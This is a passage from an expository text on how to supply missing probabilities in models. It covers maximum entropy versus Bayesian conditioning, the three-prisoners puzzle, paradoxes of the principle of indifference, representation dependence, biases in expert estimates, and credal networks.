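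| All long sequences equally probable | 0.021 | 0.039 | 0.072 | 0.136 | 0.255 | 0.478 |
| All loadings equally probable | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.067 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.543 |

Both rows come from Bayesian conditioning on the same statement, starting from equal probabilities for the faces, but only the first row gives the maximum entropy answer.

Yu nevertheless defends Skyrms. He points out that fixing any two of the probabilities of the faces, the rule for responding to messages, and the probabilities of the messages restricts the third. This holds whatever the rule. In a simplified version of his example, the rule divides all the probability between the two faces nearest to the announced mean, so 4.3 gives face 4 a probability of 0.7 and face 5 a probability of 0.3. Only messages below 2 then give any probability to face 1, so for face 1 to average 1/6, the probability of a message below 2 must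 be at least 1/6. It can't be more than 1/3, because such messages put all the probability on faces 1 and 2, which together must average 1/3.

An agent might try to avoid such restrictions by making all the possible means equally probable. If she also responds to each message by maximising entropy, her present probability for "1 or 6" must be about 0.51 instead of 1/3. She could keep 1/3 by responding in some other way, but Yu argues that she would then probably need unrelated formulas for means and variances, whereas maximum entropy handles both in the same way. He concludes that the theorem is either harmless or a problem for every way of enlarging the space. In the second case, he says, Bayesian conditioning cannot handle such information at all.

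Yu is right that no enlargement is neutral. He also sees little reason to rank one set of restrictions above another, which is harder to accept. Being nearly certain that an unexamined die has a mean of 3.5 is a much stronger commitment than giving a mean of 5 or more a 1 in 120 chance. A person can reasonably accept only the second, and then has no Bayesian reason to adopt the entropy answer.

### How the message came about

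Grünwald and Halpern (2002), in *Updating Probabilities* (not the Caticha and Giffin paper of the same title), studied the problem for ordinary events as well. They call the original space "naive" and the larger one, which includes what the agent might hear in each state, "sophisticated". They treat conditioning in the sophisticated space as correct and ask when a shortcut in the naive space gives the same result.

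Even plain conditioning can fail, as the three-prisoners puzzle shows. Two of the prisoners a, b and c will hang, and each is equally likely to be the one who lives. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will hang. The jailer, who never lies, says "b". Conditioning on "b will hang" leaves a and c equally likely to live, which raises a's chance from 1/3 to 1/2. But the answer "c" would also have raised it to 1/2, so a could have reached 1/2 without asking, which contradicts the 1/3 he started with.

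The missing information is how the jailer chooses. If c is the survivor, he has to name b, and if b is the survivor, he has to name c. He has a choice only if a is the survivor. If he then names b with probability r, a's chance of living after hearing "b" is

$$\frac{r/3}{r/3 + 1/3} = \frac{r}{1+r}.$$

| r | P(a lives) after "b" | P(a lives) after "c" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
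| 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

If the jailer chooses at random, prisoner a learns nothing about his own fate. Simple conditioning is correct after the jailer says "b" only if r = 1, and in that case hearing "c" would have meant that a was certain to hang.

The general condition, which statisticians call coarsening at random, is that the message must be equally probable in every state in which it is true. It always holds if the possible messages never overlap, as when a laboratory reports a patient's exact blood group. With two overlapping messages, as in the prisoners' case, it cannot hold for both unless the states they share have a total probability of 0 or 1. It can still hold for overlapping messages if something unrelated to the state decides which question is answered, as when a clinic picks one of two tests at random and reports the result. It also holds when a laboratory loses samples at random,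 which makes the condition useful in work on missing data.

Jeffrey's rule has a similar condition. A report that gives new probabilities to the cells of a partition must be equally probable in all the states within a cell. When the doctor raised the probability that her patient smokes from 0.2 to 0.5, she could keep the rates of coughing fixed only if her evidence was equally likely for smokers who cough and smokers who don't, and likewise among non-smokers. If all the possible reports concern the same partition, some process satisfies the condition, however probable each report is. One such process picks the report first, then a cell with the reported probabilities, and then a state within that cell.

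### Reports about overlapping events

Divergence minimisation has no comparable guarantee. Grünwald and Halpern take the simplest reports beyond the reach of Jeffrey's rule, which give probabilities for two events that overlap, such as smoking and coughing. In the doctor's original beliefs, the patient smokes with probability 0.2, coughs with probability 0.16, and does both with probability 0.08. Suppose she expects one of two equally probable reports:

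| | P(smokes) | P(coughs) | P(both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present beliefs | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.080 |
| After the first report | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.145 |
| After the second report | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.027 |
| Average of the two | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.086 |

The last column comes from minimising divergence. The reported figures average to her present ones, as they should, but the probability of both averages to 0.086 instead of 0.080. Conditioning always preserves the average, so it could not produce this column even in a larger space.

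The mismatch arises because minimising divergence leaves the odds ratio between the two events unchanged. The odds of a cough start at 2 to 3 for a smoker and 1 to 9 for a non-smoker, so the odds ratio is 6, and it stays 6 after either report. Mixing two distributions that each have an odds ratio of 6 usually gives a different ratio.

Divergence minimisation can agree with conditioning when reports are what Grünwald and Halpern call Jeffrey-like, meaning that Jeffrey's rule applied to one figure alone already yields the other. One example is a report that the patient smokes with probability 0.5 and coughs with probability 0.25. Grünwald and Halpern prove that when the agent might receive either of two reports, and at least one is not Jeffrey-like, divergence minimisation disagrees with conditioning in the larger space whichever report arrives. Jeffrey-like reports are rare, since at most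 two coughing figures qualify for any given smoking figure. With more than two possible reports, the methods can agree in other cases, but they still disagree for almost every assignment of probabilities to the reports. Grünwald and Halpern also credit Seidenfeld with showing that no larger space reproduces the divergence answer for messages like Judy's.

From these results they conclude that working in the original space is "likely to give highly misleading answers". This claim is stronger than the theorems, which prove that two numbers differ but not by how much. In the doctor's case the gap is 0.006, far less than the uncertainty in most elicited probabilities. In the prisoners' case, where ordinary conditioning gives the wrong answer, the gap can be as large as 1/2.

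The larger space is not always available either. Judy would have had to list everything the officer might say, and when he would say it, before she knew that he would speak in odds. The space can also be too large to work with. A record of which of 100 people have a disease has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, even without the messages. A modeller can still ask how they got a figure, and the answer is often enough to decide what to hold fixed.

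### Wagner's linguist and Majerník's problem

Jeffrey's rule also fails to apply when the evidence concerns a second variable that is only logically related to the first. Wagner (1992), in *Generalized probability kinematics*, extended the rule to such cases and claimed that the extension conflicts with maximum entropy. In his example, a linguist meets a stranger who is a Catholic northerner with probability 0.2, a Catholic southerner with 0.3, a Protestant northerner with 0.4 and a Protestant southerner with 0.1. The stranger mutters something, and the linguist thinks it was one of four phrases:

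| Phrase | Probability | Possible speakers |
|---|---|---|
| A Catholic piety | 0.4 | Catholics |
| An insult to Protestants | 0.3 | Catholics |
| A southern regionalism | 0.2 | southerners |
| Slang used everywhere | 0.1 | anyone |

The groups of speakers overlap, so they do not form a partition. Wagner's rule divides each phrase's probability among its possible speakers in proportion to their prior probabilities. Two fifths of Catholics and three fifths of all inhabitants are northerners, so the stranger is a northerner with probability 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.34.

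One can also read the evidence as a set of lower bounds. Catholics must have a probability of at least 0.7, southerners at least 0.2, and everyone except Protestant northerners at least 0.9, since the slang is all a Protestant northerner could have used. The distribution that satisfies these bounds and diverges least from the old distribution gives northerners a probability of 0.40.

Lukits (2015) replied in *Maximum Entropy and Probability Kinematics Constrained by Conditionals* that the conflict disappears when the linguist has a joint distribution over speakers and phrases. He approached the problem through a question from Vladimír Majerník, who had shown that maximum entropy gives the overall (marginal) probabilities of two variables when we know all the conditional probabilities linking them.

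Lukits considered the converse case, where the marginal probabilities are known and the conditional ones are missing. If every combination of values is possible, maximum entropy makes the variables independent. A modeller who knows only that a disease has probability 0.1 and a symptom has probability 0.14 would therefore enter 0.14 in both rows of the symptom's table, even if half of the people with the disease have the symptom.

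In the linguist's case, some combinations are impossible. Lukits first maximises the entropy of the joint distribution, with an extra row for the stranger saying none of the four phrases. He then minimises the divergence from that distribution once the linguist has heard the stranger speak. This gives Wagner's answer, 0.34, and Lukits concludes that maximum entropy generalises Wagner's rule instead of contradicting it.

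The agreement depends on the four phrases having been very improbable at first. The calculation gives 0.34 if their total probability was 0.01, but 0.38 if it was 0.5. A Catholic southerner could say any of the four phrases and a Protestant northerner only one, and maximising entropy makes a given speaker equally likely to say any of the phrases open to them. When the phrases are common, this assumption about who says what changes the proportions that Wagner's rule holds fixed. The linguist could replace the assumption with knowledge of how people in that country talk.

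## Objections to equal probabilities: partitions, parameters and descriptions

Maximising entropy requires a list of states, which someone has to choose before the calculation starts. The value assigned to a missing probability can depend on seemingly minor choices, such as whether a laboratory result has two possible values or five, or whether a radiologist records a tumour's diameter or its volume. This dependence is the oldest objection to equal probabilities, and it also applies to maximum entropy.

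### A missing row

Suppose a patient has a disease with probability 1/2. A blood test gives a high reading in 60 per cent of people with the disease. Nobody has measured how often it does so in people without the disease, so that row of the table is empty. If the test result has two values, "high" and "not high", the default for the empty row is 0.5, and a high reading raises the probability of the disease to

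$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = 0.545.$$

The laboratory then redesigns its form and replaces "not high" with "very low", "low", "normal" and "slightly raised". The empty row now has five entries, so the default for "high" is 0.2. With that default, the same reading raises the probability of the disease to 0.75, although nobody has learned anything new about the disease or the test.

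| Values of the test result | Default for a high reading without the disease | P(disease) after a high reading |
|---|---|---|
| high; not high | 0.5 | 0.545 |
| high; four kinds of "not high" | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| high; nineteen kinds of "not high" | 0.05 | 0.923 |
| four kinds of "high"; not high | 0.8 | 0.429 |

In the last line, the reading even counts as evidence against the disease.

The problem arises when one row is measured and the other is empty, because changing the form changes the default but not the measured 0.6. If both rows were empty, they would get the same default, and a high reading would leave the probability of disease at 1/2 on any form. Sequential maximisation doesn't help, because it also fills an empty row with equal probabilities.

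Knowing the overall rate of high readings would solve the problem. If 40 per cent of all the clinic's patients have high readings, the missing entry must be 0.2 whatever the form looks like, because 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. The objection applies when the overall rate is unknown.

### Countries, urns and cards

Keynes gave several examples of this kind in *A Treatise on Probability*. Someone who knows nothing about the size of any country has no reason to think a man more likely to live in France than in Great Britain, or in France than in Ireland. If these are the only three possibilities, the probability that he lives in France is 1/3. But the same person has no reason to think France more likely than the British Isles, which makes the probability 1/2. Keynes considered the reply that the number of named parts is evidence about where people live, and found it implausible.

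In another of his examples, ignorance leads to certainty. If a lack of evidence gives "this is red" a probability of 1/2, it should also give "this is a red book" a probability of 1/2. The probability that the thing is a book, given that it is red, is then 1.

Keynes's restriction to indivisible alternatives removes the contradiction about the countries if we define "country" so that no country contains another. In the blood test, the restriction rules out 0.2 as well as 0.5, because "normal" can be divided into many narrower ranges, so we still can't fill in the row.

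Keynes's other condition was that the evidence must be symmetrical, and he applied it to a dispute about urns. Suppose an urn holds four balls, each black or white, and we know nothing else. We could give each of the five possible numbers of black balls a probability of 1/5. Or we could give each of the 16 ways of colouring the individual balls a probability of 1/16, which makes two black balls more probable (6/16) than one (4/16). Keynes argued that only the second assignment is legitimate, because two black balls can arise in six ways and one in four, so our knowledge about those two numbers is not symmetrical.

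Under his choice, drawing a black ball doesn't change the probability that the next one is black, which remains 1/2. He accepted this awkward consequence, which also follows from treating all sequences of coin tosses as equally probable. If all numbers of black balls are equally probable, the next ball is black with probability 2/3. He took a similar example from von Kries, with two face-down cards from different packs. After one card turns out to be black, the other is black with probability 1/2 or 2/3, depending on which alternatives were treated as equally probable.

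This matters for any row that will receive data later. Suppose the laboratory tests ten people without the disease and finds one high reading. If every value of the unknown probability was equally probable beforehand, the new estimate is (1 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 0.17. If every sequence of high and not-high readings was equally probable, the estimate stays at 0.5 whatever the results. Both starting points give 0.5 for the first person, so a default of 0.5 doesn't show which one the modeller has adopted.

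### Quantities with more than one scale

A measured quantity has no smallest parts to count, and it can often be measured in more than one way. Keynes took an example from von Kries about specific volume, the volume of a fixed mass of a substance. Suppose we know only that the specific volume lies between 1 and 3. If equal ranges of specific volume are equally probable, the probability that it is below 2 is 1/2. But density is 1 divided by specific volume, so the density lies between 1/3 and 1. If equal ranges of density are equally probable instead, the probability that the specific volume is below 2 is 3/4.

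The best-known version is the cube factory in van Fraassen's *Indifference* (1989). A factory makes cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. What is the probability that the next cube has an edge of up to 1 cm?

| Quantity with equal probability for equal ranges | Possible range | Favourable range | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge length | up to 2 cm | up to 1 cm | 1/2 |
| Area of a side | up to 4 cm² | up to 1 cm² | 1/4 |
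| Volume | up to 8 cm³ | up to 1 cm³ | 1/8 |

This problem arises when a modeller divides a continuous variable into categories. Suppose tumours measure up to 4 cm across and "small" means up to 2 cm. The default probability of "small" in an empty row is 1/2 if the modeller treats all diameters as equally likely, and 1/8 if the modeller treats all volumes as equally likely and assumes tumours are spheres. If 60 per cent of patients with a disease have small tumours and the row for other patients is empty, finding a small tumour raises the probability of the disease from 1/2 to 0.545 with the first default and to 0.83 with the second.

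There is an ingenious partial answer. If the problem would be the same in inches as in centimetres, the probabilities should not change when we multiply every length by a constant. For quantities that are always positive, this requires the probability of a range from a to b to be proportional to ln b − ln a. Suppose the cubes have edges between 1 and 3 cm. The probability of an edge below 2 cm is then

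$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 3} = \frac{2\ln 2}{2\ln 3} = \frac{3\ln 2}{3\ln 3} = 0.631,$$

whether we work with edges, areas or volumes, since squaring or cubing a quantity only multiplies its logarithm by 2 or 3. The rule also gives 0.631 for the specific volume, and the corresponding range of densities gets the same probability. It can't handle the original factory, because a range that goes down to zero would have infinite weight.

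The logarithmic rule fails when one quantity is not a power of another. Van Fraassen credits Peter Milne with showing this for a glass that contains 10 cc of wine and water, with at least 1 cc of each. The probability that at least 5 cc is water is 0.27 if we apply the rule to the share of water, 0.5 if we apply it to the ratio of wine to water, and 0.73 if we apply it to the share of wine.

An unknown table entry resembles the glass of wine and water, since a probability is a share and odds are a ratio. For a yes-or-no row, the choice of scale matters less than it might seem, because any distribution over the unknown share that treats the two liquids alike has an average of 1/2, whichever scale the modeller used to construct it. The default of 0.5 therefore depends on whether the modeller should treat the two values alike, which is reasonable for wine and water but has no obvious justification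 for "high" and "not high".

### Bertrand's chord and Jaynes's symmetries

Joseph Bertrand published several such paradoxes in the late nineteenth century. In the most famous one, we draw a chord of a circle at random and want the probability that it is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle.

| What is uniform | When the chord is longer than the side | Probability |
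|---|---|---|
| The position of one end on the circle, with the other end fixed | the end falls in the third of the circle opposite the fixed end | 1/3 |
| The chord's distance from the centre | the distance is less than half the radius | 1/2 |
| The position of the chord's midpoint inside the circle | the midpoint falls inside a circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

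Jaynes replied in *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973) that the question has only one answer. Bertrand didn't give the circle's size or position. *what makes a probability question well defined part ii*, an online essay, illustrates this with two observers looking at circles of different sizes in different places. They have the same information, so they should give the same answer. Jaynes called this approach the principle of transformation groups. One asks which changes would leave the problem the same and looks for a distribution that those changes don't affect, instead of asking which alternatives seem equal.

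If long straws are thrown onto a floor with many circles drawn on it, the same rule should describe the chords of every circle. If the rule with uniform ends holds for one large circle, the straws that also cross a concentric circle of half the radius make long chords of the smaller circle with probability 0.48, not 1/3. The midpoint rule passes that test, but for a small circle far from the centre of the large one it gives about 1/2 instead of 1/4. Only the rule with uniform distance gives the same answer, 1/2, for every circle. Jaynes reports that an experiment confirmed it.

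Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes’ Principle of Transformation Groups*, argues that the symmetries do not pick out one answer. He derives all three answers from the same requirements, that rotating, resizing or moving the circle should make no difference. Their mathematical consequences depend on how someone selects the chord. If a person spins a pointer at the centre twice to choose the two ends, moving the circle moves the pointer with it, and the answer is 1/3 for every circle. If darts land evenly over the whole floor and each dart marks a midpoint, the answer is 1/4 for every circle. The straws lead to 1/2 because throwing long straws is one particular way to select a chord. Drory also describes a simple experiment that supports a symmetry argument but gives a different answer from Jaynes's.

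The pointer example makes Drory's point hard to resist, but symmetry can still be useful when the procedure is clear. In Buffon's needle problem, someone drops a needle onto a floor with parallel lines two needle lengths apart. If all angles and all distances from the nearest line are equally probable, the needle touches a line with probability 1/π, or 0.318. Van Fraassen reports that repeated experiments agree closely with this value. Instead of all angles, one could treat all distances between the needle's two ends, measured at right angles to the lines, as equally probable. That gives 0.25, but the assumption would no longer hold if someone rotated the lines. Van Fraassen accepts that symmetry leads to a good choice here, but adds that this success depends on the physical situation having the assumed symmetries, which reasoning alone cannot guarantee.

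If exchanging any two of a variable's listed values leaves the problem the same, the values get equal probabilities. A modeller can use this rule to give six identical pumps equal probabilities of failing first. The rule doesn't help with the blood test, where exchanging "high" and "normal" changes the problem, and it can't determine how many values to list. According to van Fraassen, Jaynes himself conceded that the ambiguity remains in the wine and water problem.

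### Defences of the principle

Some philosophers reply that the contradictions come from how people apply the principle. In Roger White's version of the factory example, the factory makes square plates with sides of up to 2 inches. Suppose our evidence equally supports a side below 1 inch and a side above 1 inch, and also equally supports areas of 0–1, 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4 square inches. A side below 1 inch means an area of 0–1, and a side above 1 inch means an area of 1–4, so the evidence supports these two ranges of area equally. It also supports 0–1 and 1–2 equally, so it must support 1–4 and 1–2 equally. This is absurd, because the range 1–4 includes 1–2 and two other ranges with just as much support. Since the absurdity arises without using probabilities, White concludes that the mistake is in one of the judgements about equal support, and not in the principle of indifference, which only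 turns such judgements into numbers.

This defends the principle well as a philosophical thesis, but it gives a modeller little help. The row is empty because there is no evidence either way. If a lack of evidence doesn't establish equal support, the modeller has no grounds for applying the principle.

Benjamin Eva restates the principle of indifference in terms of comparisons. He rejects a version in which a person without evidence must be equally confident in any two propositions, and defends one that allows the person to make no comparison. Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, argues that no probability distribution represents complete ignorance. He holds that an ignorant person has the same degree of belief in every outcome that is neither certain nor impossible, and in each of its parts. "Not high" and "normal" would then get the same value, however the form divides the outcomes.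 Both proposals avoid the contradictions, but neither provides a number for the table.

Huemer's *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* proposes what it calls a partial solution, applying equal probabilities to whatever comes first in the order of explanation. If a machine in the cube factory sets the edge length, the volume follows from it, and 1/2 is the better answer. If the machine pours a measured amount of metal into an adjustable mould, the volume comes first, and 1/8 is better. In a network, this fits well with sequential maximisation, which deals with causes before effects. It is less helpful within a single row, because the categories on a laboratory form don't explain anything. A modeller would need some idea of what determines the readings, and one who had that would probably not be using a default. Schwarz identifies the same difficulty in *Simplicity and indifference*,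 where he says the tricky part is explaining which alternatives count as similar.

Swanson defines the principle of indifference precisely, using permutations of the symbols in a formal language. Roughly, if swapping some symbols leaves all of a person's assumptions unchanged, two statements that the swap turns into each other get the same probability. He applies this to coins, coloured balls, a point on a rod and Bertrand's chord. Under such a definition, five named test results can be interchangeable if the assumptions are the same for each. A statement and its denial are not interchangeable in this way, because "not" belongs to the logic and isn't a name that can be swapped. This is why giving each of them 0.5 needs more justification than people usually offer. The modeller must still decide which names the language contains.

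### The price of ignoring the description

Joseph Halpern and Daphne Koller asked in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* whether some other method could avoid the problem. In one of their examples, nobody knows whether an object is colourful. With a single yes-or-no variable, maximum entropy gives a probability of 1/2 that it is. With separate yes-or-no variables for red, blue and green, the probability is 7/8, because seven of the eight combinations include at least one colour. If the colours exclude one another, there are four states (red, blue, green and none of these), and the probability is 3/4.

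The problem remains when the knowledge base isn't empty. Suppose half of all birds fly. If the variables are "bird" and "flies", the maximum-entropy probability that something is a bird is 1/2. If they are "bird" and "flying bird", it is 2/3. The second description has only three states (flying birds, other birds and everything else), because it doesn't distinguish non-birds that fly from those that don't.

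Halpern and Koller consider a very general class of methods, each of which keeps some of the distributions that satisfy the knowledge base and concludes whatever is true of all those it keeps. The class includes maximum entropy, which keeps one distribution, and pure logical entailment, which keeps them all. They then examine two ways of requiring that the choice of description not affect the conclusions.

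The stricter requirement is that conclusions about the old vocabulary should never change when we add new vocabulary and statements linking the two, provided those statements don't restrict the old probabilities. Halpern and Koller call this robustness, and prove that a robust method can conclude almost nothing beyond what the knowledge base entails. If the method concludes that a probability lies strictly between two numbers, the knowledge base already implied that the probability lies between them or equals one of them. The proof assumes only that the method accepts any range for the probability of an event, can combine two knowledge bases it accepts, and still accepts a knowledge base when unrelated variables are added. For the empty row, such a method would conclude at most that the entry is strictly between 0 and 1.

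The weaker requirement is that a method should give corresponding answers under every faithful translation from one description to another. A faithful translation matches every event in one description with an event in the other. It preserves "or" and "not", and one event implies another after translation exactly when it did before. If a method meets this requirement and the knowledge base contains only claims that particular things are true, the method can again reach only the trivial conclusions that an event is certain, impossible, or somewhere in between.

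The four colour states illustrate the reason. Suppose the method gives "colourful" a definite probability α when nothing is known. One faithful translation matches "colourful" with "red", so red must have probability α. The same is true of blue, green and colourless, so α = 1/4. But another faithful translation matches "colourful" with "red, blue or green", which would then have probability 3/4 instead of α.

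The test is a little less restrictive for knowledge bases that contain actual probabilities, but the examples of methods that pass it are not very useful. One such method raises the lower bound on an event's probability from 1/4 to 1/3 when that bound is the only information in the knowledge base, and otherwise concludes only what logic requires. Halpern and Koller also prove that no method can pass the test if it treats unrelated variables as independent by default. This default was one of the main attractions of maximum entropy in the consistency arguments, so anyone who wants it must accept that the results depend to some extent on how the problem is described.

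One response is that a description carries information, because people choose categories for a reason. A doctor who distinguishes four kinds of low reading may do so because all four are common. Halpern and Koller have some sympathy with this but point out an uncomfortable consequence. Two agents with different sensors, and therefore different vocabularies, would hold different opinions about how far away a tree is before either had observed anything. If they exchanged sensors, they would have to exchange opinions too.

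They therefore propose a compromise: the modeller decides which changes of description are reasonable, and the method's conclusions must stay the same under only those changes. The method starts from a set of initial distributions for each description and updates each distribution by minimising divergence. Its conclusions are unchanged by a translation between descriptions exactly when the initial sets match under that translation. Maximum entropy starts from the uniform distribution, so its conclusions do not change when every state splits into the same number of new states. For example, dividing each of the four blood groups into rhesus positive and rhesus negative leaves the default for each group at 1/4. Adding three new kinds of "not high" does not split the states equally.

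Halpern and Koller also construct a method that keeps independence as a default. It starts with all distributions in which the variables are independent. Its conclusions stay the same if the modeller faithfully redescribes each variable separately. This is attractive for a network, where modellers often split the values of one variable. However, the method supplies only independence and doesn't choose a probability for "high", because the distributions it starts with include every possible value.

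### Choosing a starting distribution

These results show that the uniform starting point causes the problem, not minimising divergence. Probabilities that match across two descriptions at the start still match after any update. So a modeller revising an existing network doesn't have to worry about how finely the states are divided.

A modeller with an empty row can use the same fact by starting from a non-uniform reference distribution. Suppose a survey of the general population found high readings in 15 per cent of people. Using the survey as the reference gives "high" a default of 0.15, whether the other 85 per cent is divided into four categories or nineteen. The measured row for people with the disease could also serve as the reference. Both rows would then have 0.6 for "high", and the probability of disease after a high reading would stay at 1/2 on every form. That result is stable,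 but choosing this reference amounts to assuming that the test is useless.

Sometimes the way the categories were chosen provides the reference. If the laboratory chose its five bands so that each contains a fifth of healthy people, then 0.2 is correct for the empty row and 0.5 is wrong. If it chose them as round numbers on the machine's scale, there is no particular reason to prefer either number. Asking the laboratory how it chose the bands is likely to settle more than further thought about indifference.

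Continuous quantities need a reference, because a distribution that is uniform in edge length is not uniform in volume. A related problem arises when we condition on an event with probability zero. Trésor and Lukashchuk (2025), in *A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle*, give an example with two independent quantities that each follow a standard normal distribution. We learn that they are equal and want the distribution of their common value x. If we express the equality as "their difference is 0", the density is proportional to exp(−x²), which is greatest at x = 0. If we express it as "their ratio is 1", the density is proportional to |x| exp(−x²), which is zero at x = 0.

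The two answers differ because they come from taking the line where the quantities are equal as the limit of different thin regions. Requiring the difference to be almost 0 gives a strip of constant width, while requiring the ratio to be almost 1 gives a pair of wedges that narrow to a point at zero, so values near zero get little weight. Keynes argued much the same about Bertrand's chord in 1921, treating a chord as the limit of a thin area and attributing the different answers to areas of different shapes.

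Trésor and Lukashchuk require the modeller to state a metric, a rule for measuring the distance between any two states. They minimise divergence from the original distribution while keeping the average squared distance from the line below a bound, and let that bound shrink to zero. At each stage, the solution is the original density multiplied by exp(−a d²), where d is the distance from the line (capped at some fixed value) and a grows as the bound shrinks. With ordinary distance on the plane, this gives the answer for the strip. They prove that the result is unique for a given metric, give a condition under which it exists, and show that it agrees with ordinary conditioning when the event has positive probability.

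They show that evidence can bear on the choice of metric, though they don't claim to have removed that choice. In an experiment where they knew the geometry of the measurement, ignoring it could produce badly calibrated probabilities. They also used data on ancient magnetic fields, where researchers disagree about the geometry, to compare candidate metrics. An ordinary table with a few categories doesn't need this machinery, but the modeller can likewise treat the reference as a stated assumption that data might later count against.

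### Human estimates

Asking an expert does not avoid the problem, because experts' answers also depend on the categories. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that when people assign probabilities to a list of n events, their answers are biased towards 1/n for each event. Fox and Clemen suggest that people typically begin with equal probabilities and then adjust them too little for what they know.

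The wording of a question alone can suggest a list of possibilities. Asking how likely it is that Sunday will be the hottest day of next week can suggest two possibilities (Sunday or not Sunday) or seven (one for each day), depending on the phrasing. In four studies, people's answers shifted towards 1/2 or 1/7 accordingly.

Conditional probabilities, which a table needs, have the same problem. In *Partition-Edit-Count*, Fox describes people as dividing the possibilities into events, crossing out those that the condition excludes, and counting the rest. As this account predicts, irrelevant information, small changes in wording and the grouping of events all affected people's answers. The account also fits the tempting answer of 1/2 in the three-prisoners puzzle, which comes from counting the two remaining prisoners.

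An expert's answer that is close to the default is therefore only weak support for it, since the list of categories may have influenced both. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a model of this bias to look for better ways of asking people for probabilities. In the model, a stated probability is a weighted average of the person's actual support for the event and an equal share among the categories. Suppose an expert's knowledge supports a probability of 0.10 for a high reading in healthy people, and she gives the equal share a weight of 0.3. With two categories she will say 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.22, and with five she will say 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.13.

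If the model is right, asking her both questions reveals the bias. The two equal shares differ by 0.3 and her answers differ by 0.09, so the weight must be 0.09/0.3 = 0.3, and removing its effect from either answer gives 0.10. This works only if the weight is the same both times and she doesn't adjust her second answer to match her first, so it would be better to ask the questions on different days.

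## Intervals, causal templates and other ways to handle the gap

All the methods so far produce a complete table that doesn't show which entries came from data. A 0.5 that a program filled in looks the same as a 0.5 that a laboratory estimated from thousands of people. This objection applies to any single number, however carefully chosen.

Whether a probability was measured or filled in by default can affect the decision to gather more data. In the blood-test example, 60 per cent of people with the disease get a high reading, as does an unknown proportion r of people without it. With the default of r = 0.5, a high reading raises the probability of the disease from 1/2 to 0.545. Suppose a doctor treats only patients whose probability is above 0.7, which requires r to be below 0.257. The value 0.5 is enough to decide against treatment now, whether it was measured or assumed. If the laboratory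 measured it in 2,000 people, further measurement would be a waste of money. If it is only a default, testing ten healthy people could easily change the policy.

### Keeping every admissible distribution

One alternative is to leave the missing probabilities unspecified. A credal set contains all the distributions compatible with what is known, and a credal network has such a set for each row of each table. Mauá, de Campos and colleagues (2013), in *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks*, note that credal sets separate randomness from ignorance, which a single distribution can't do. The measured row's set has one member, r = 0.5, and the empty row's set has every value from 0 to 1. The answer to a question is then a pair of bounds, so the probability of the disease after a high reading is between 0.375 and 1.

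In the two-cause example, the credal set contains every table in which t, the probability of C with both causes, is between 0.8 and 1. The probability of C for a person with neither cause is then between 0 and 0.2. Separate bounds for each row leave out some of what the modeller knows, because the rows' probabilities change together. If someone enters the bounds as four separate intervals, P(C given A) can be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8, although the study found 0.7. Many credal networks specify each row separately, so they lose information that covers several rows.

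Bounds can also show that a point value is near the edge of the possible range. In the network from Lukasiewicz, sequential maximisation gave 0.64, while the range was 0.63 to 0.84. A person who acts only when the probability exceeds 0.7 would not act if given only the 0.64, but would see from the bounds that the probability could be on either side of 0.7.

Leaving the probability open is also the main drawback of intervals, because an interval may not settle a decision. Zaffalon and Miranda (2009), in *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness*, explain the bounds in terms of betting. The lower bound gives the highest price at which someone would buy a bet, and the upper bound gives the lowest price at which they would sell it. For a bet that pays $100 if a person with neither cause has C, these prices are $0 and $20. At $10 they would neither buy nor sell.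 A doctor deciding whether to screen that person can't abstain like this. She could plan for the worst case and assume 20 per cent, but she would then be using a single number instead of the interval.

Lukasiewicz describes working with the whole set of distributions as very cautious and choosing one as "credulous", since the chosen distribution may be wrong. He chooses one because this avoids the ambiguities of working with the whole set and lets modellers use ordinary Bayesian network software.

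Too much caution can also discard knowledge. Zaffalon and Miranda discuss a related problem where the table is complete but some of a patient's findings are missing. In their example, a doctor has two of seven findings and wants the probability of lung cancer. Under a fully cautious rule, the doctor computes it for all 32 ways of completing the other five and reports the lowest and highest results. If the doctor knows that three of those findings are missing purely by chance, these bounds are "much too weak". Under Zaffalon and Miranda's rule, the doctor averages over those three in the usual way and takes bounds over only the four completions of the other two. A modeller can treat tables similarly, and keep intervals only for the rows where there is no good reason to prefer one value.

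The computation is harder too. An ordinary network calculation adds and multiplies table entries in a convenient order, but *CREPO* (2021) explains that in a credal network each combination has to be done separately for all the elements of the credal sets. With 30 incomplete yes-or-no rows, trying every combination of endpoints would take more than a billion calculations. An algorithm called 2U finds exact bounds quickly if all the variables are yes-or-no and at most one path connects any two of them. Trees are easy for ordinary Bayesian networks, but Mauá and colleagues prove that for credal networks the problem is NP-hard even on trees whose variables have three values, so a fast general method is unlikely.

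That result assumes "strong independence", which means that the variables are independent in the one true distribution, but we don't know which distribution that is. A weaker notion, epistemic irrelevance, requires only that learning one variable doesn't change the bounds on the other. Inference in trees then becomes easy, but the answers change. Suppose two independent coins each land heads with a probability between 0.4 and 0.5. The probability that they match is at least 0.5 under strong independence and at least 5/11, or about 0.455, under epistemic irrelevance. Strong independence seems the better reading for a missing table entry, which is usually a definite frequency that nobody has measured.

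### A distribution over the missing number

Bounds show which values are possible but not how plausible each one is. If the laboratory tests ten healthy people and finds one high reading, every r strictly between 0 and 1 is still possible, so the bounds don't change. To learn from such data, the modeller needs a second-order distribution, which assigns probabilities to the possible values of r.

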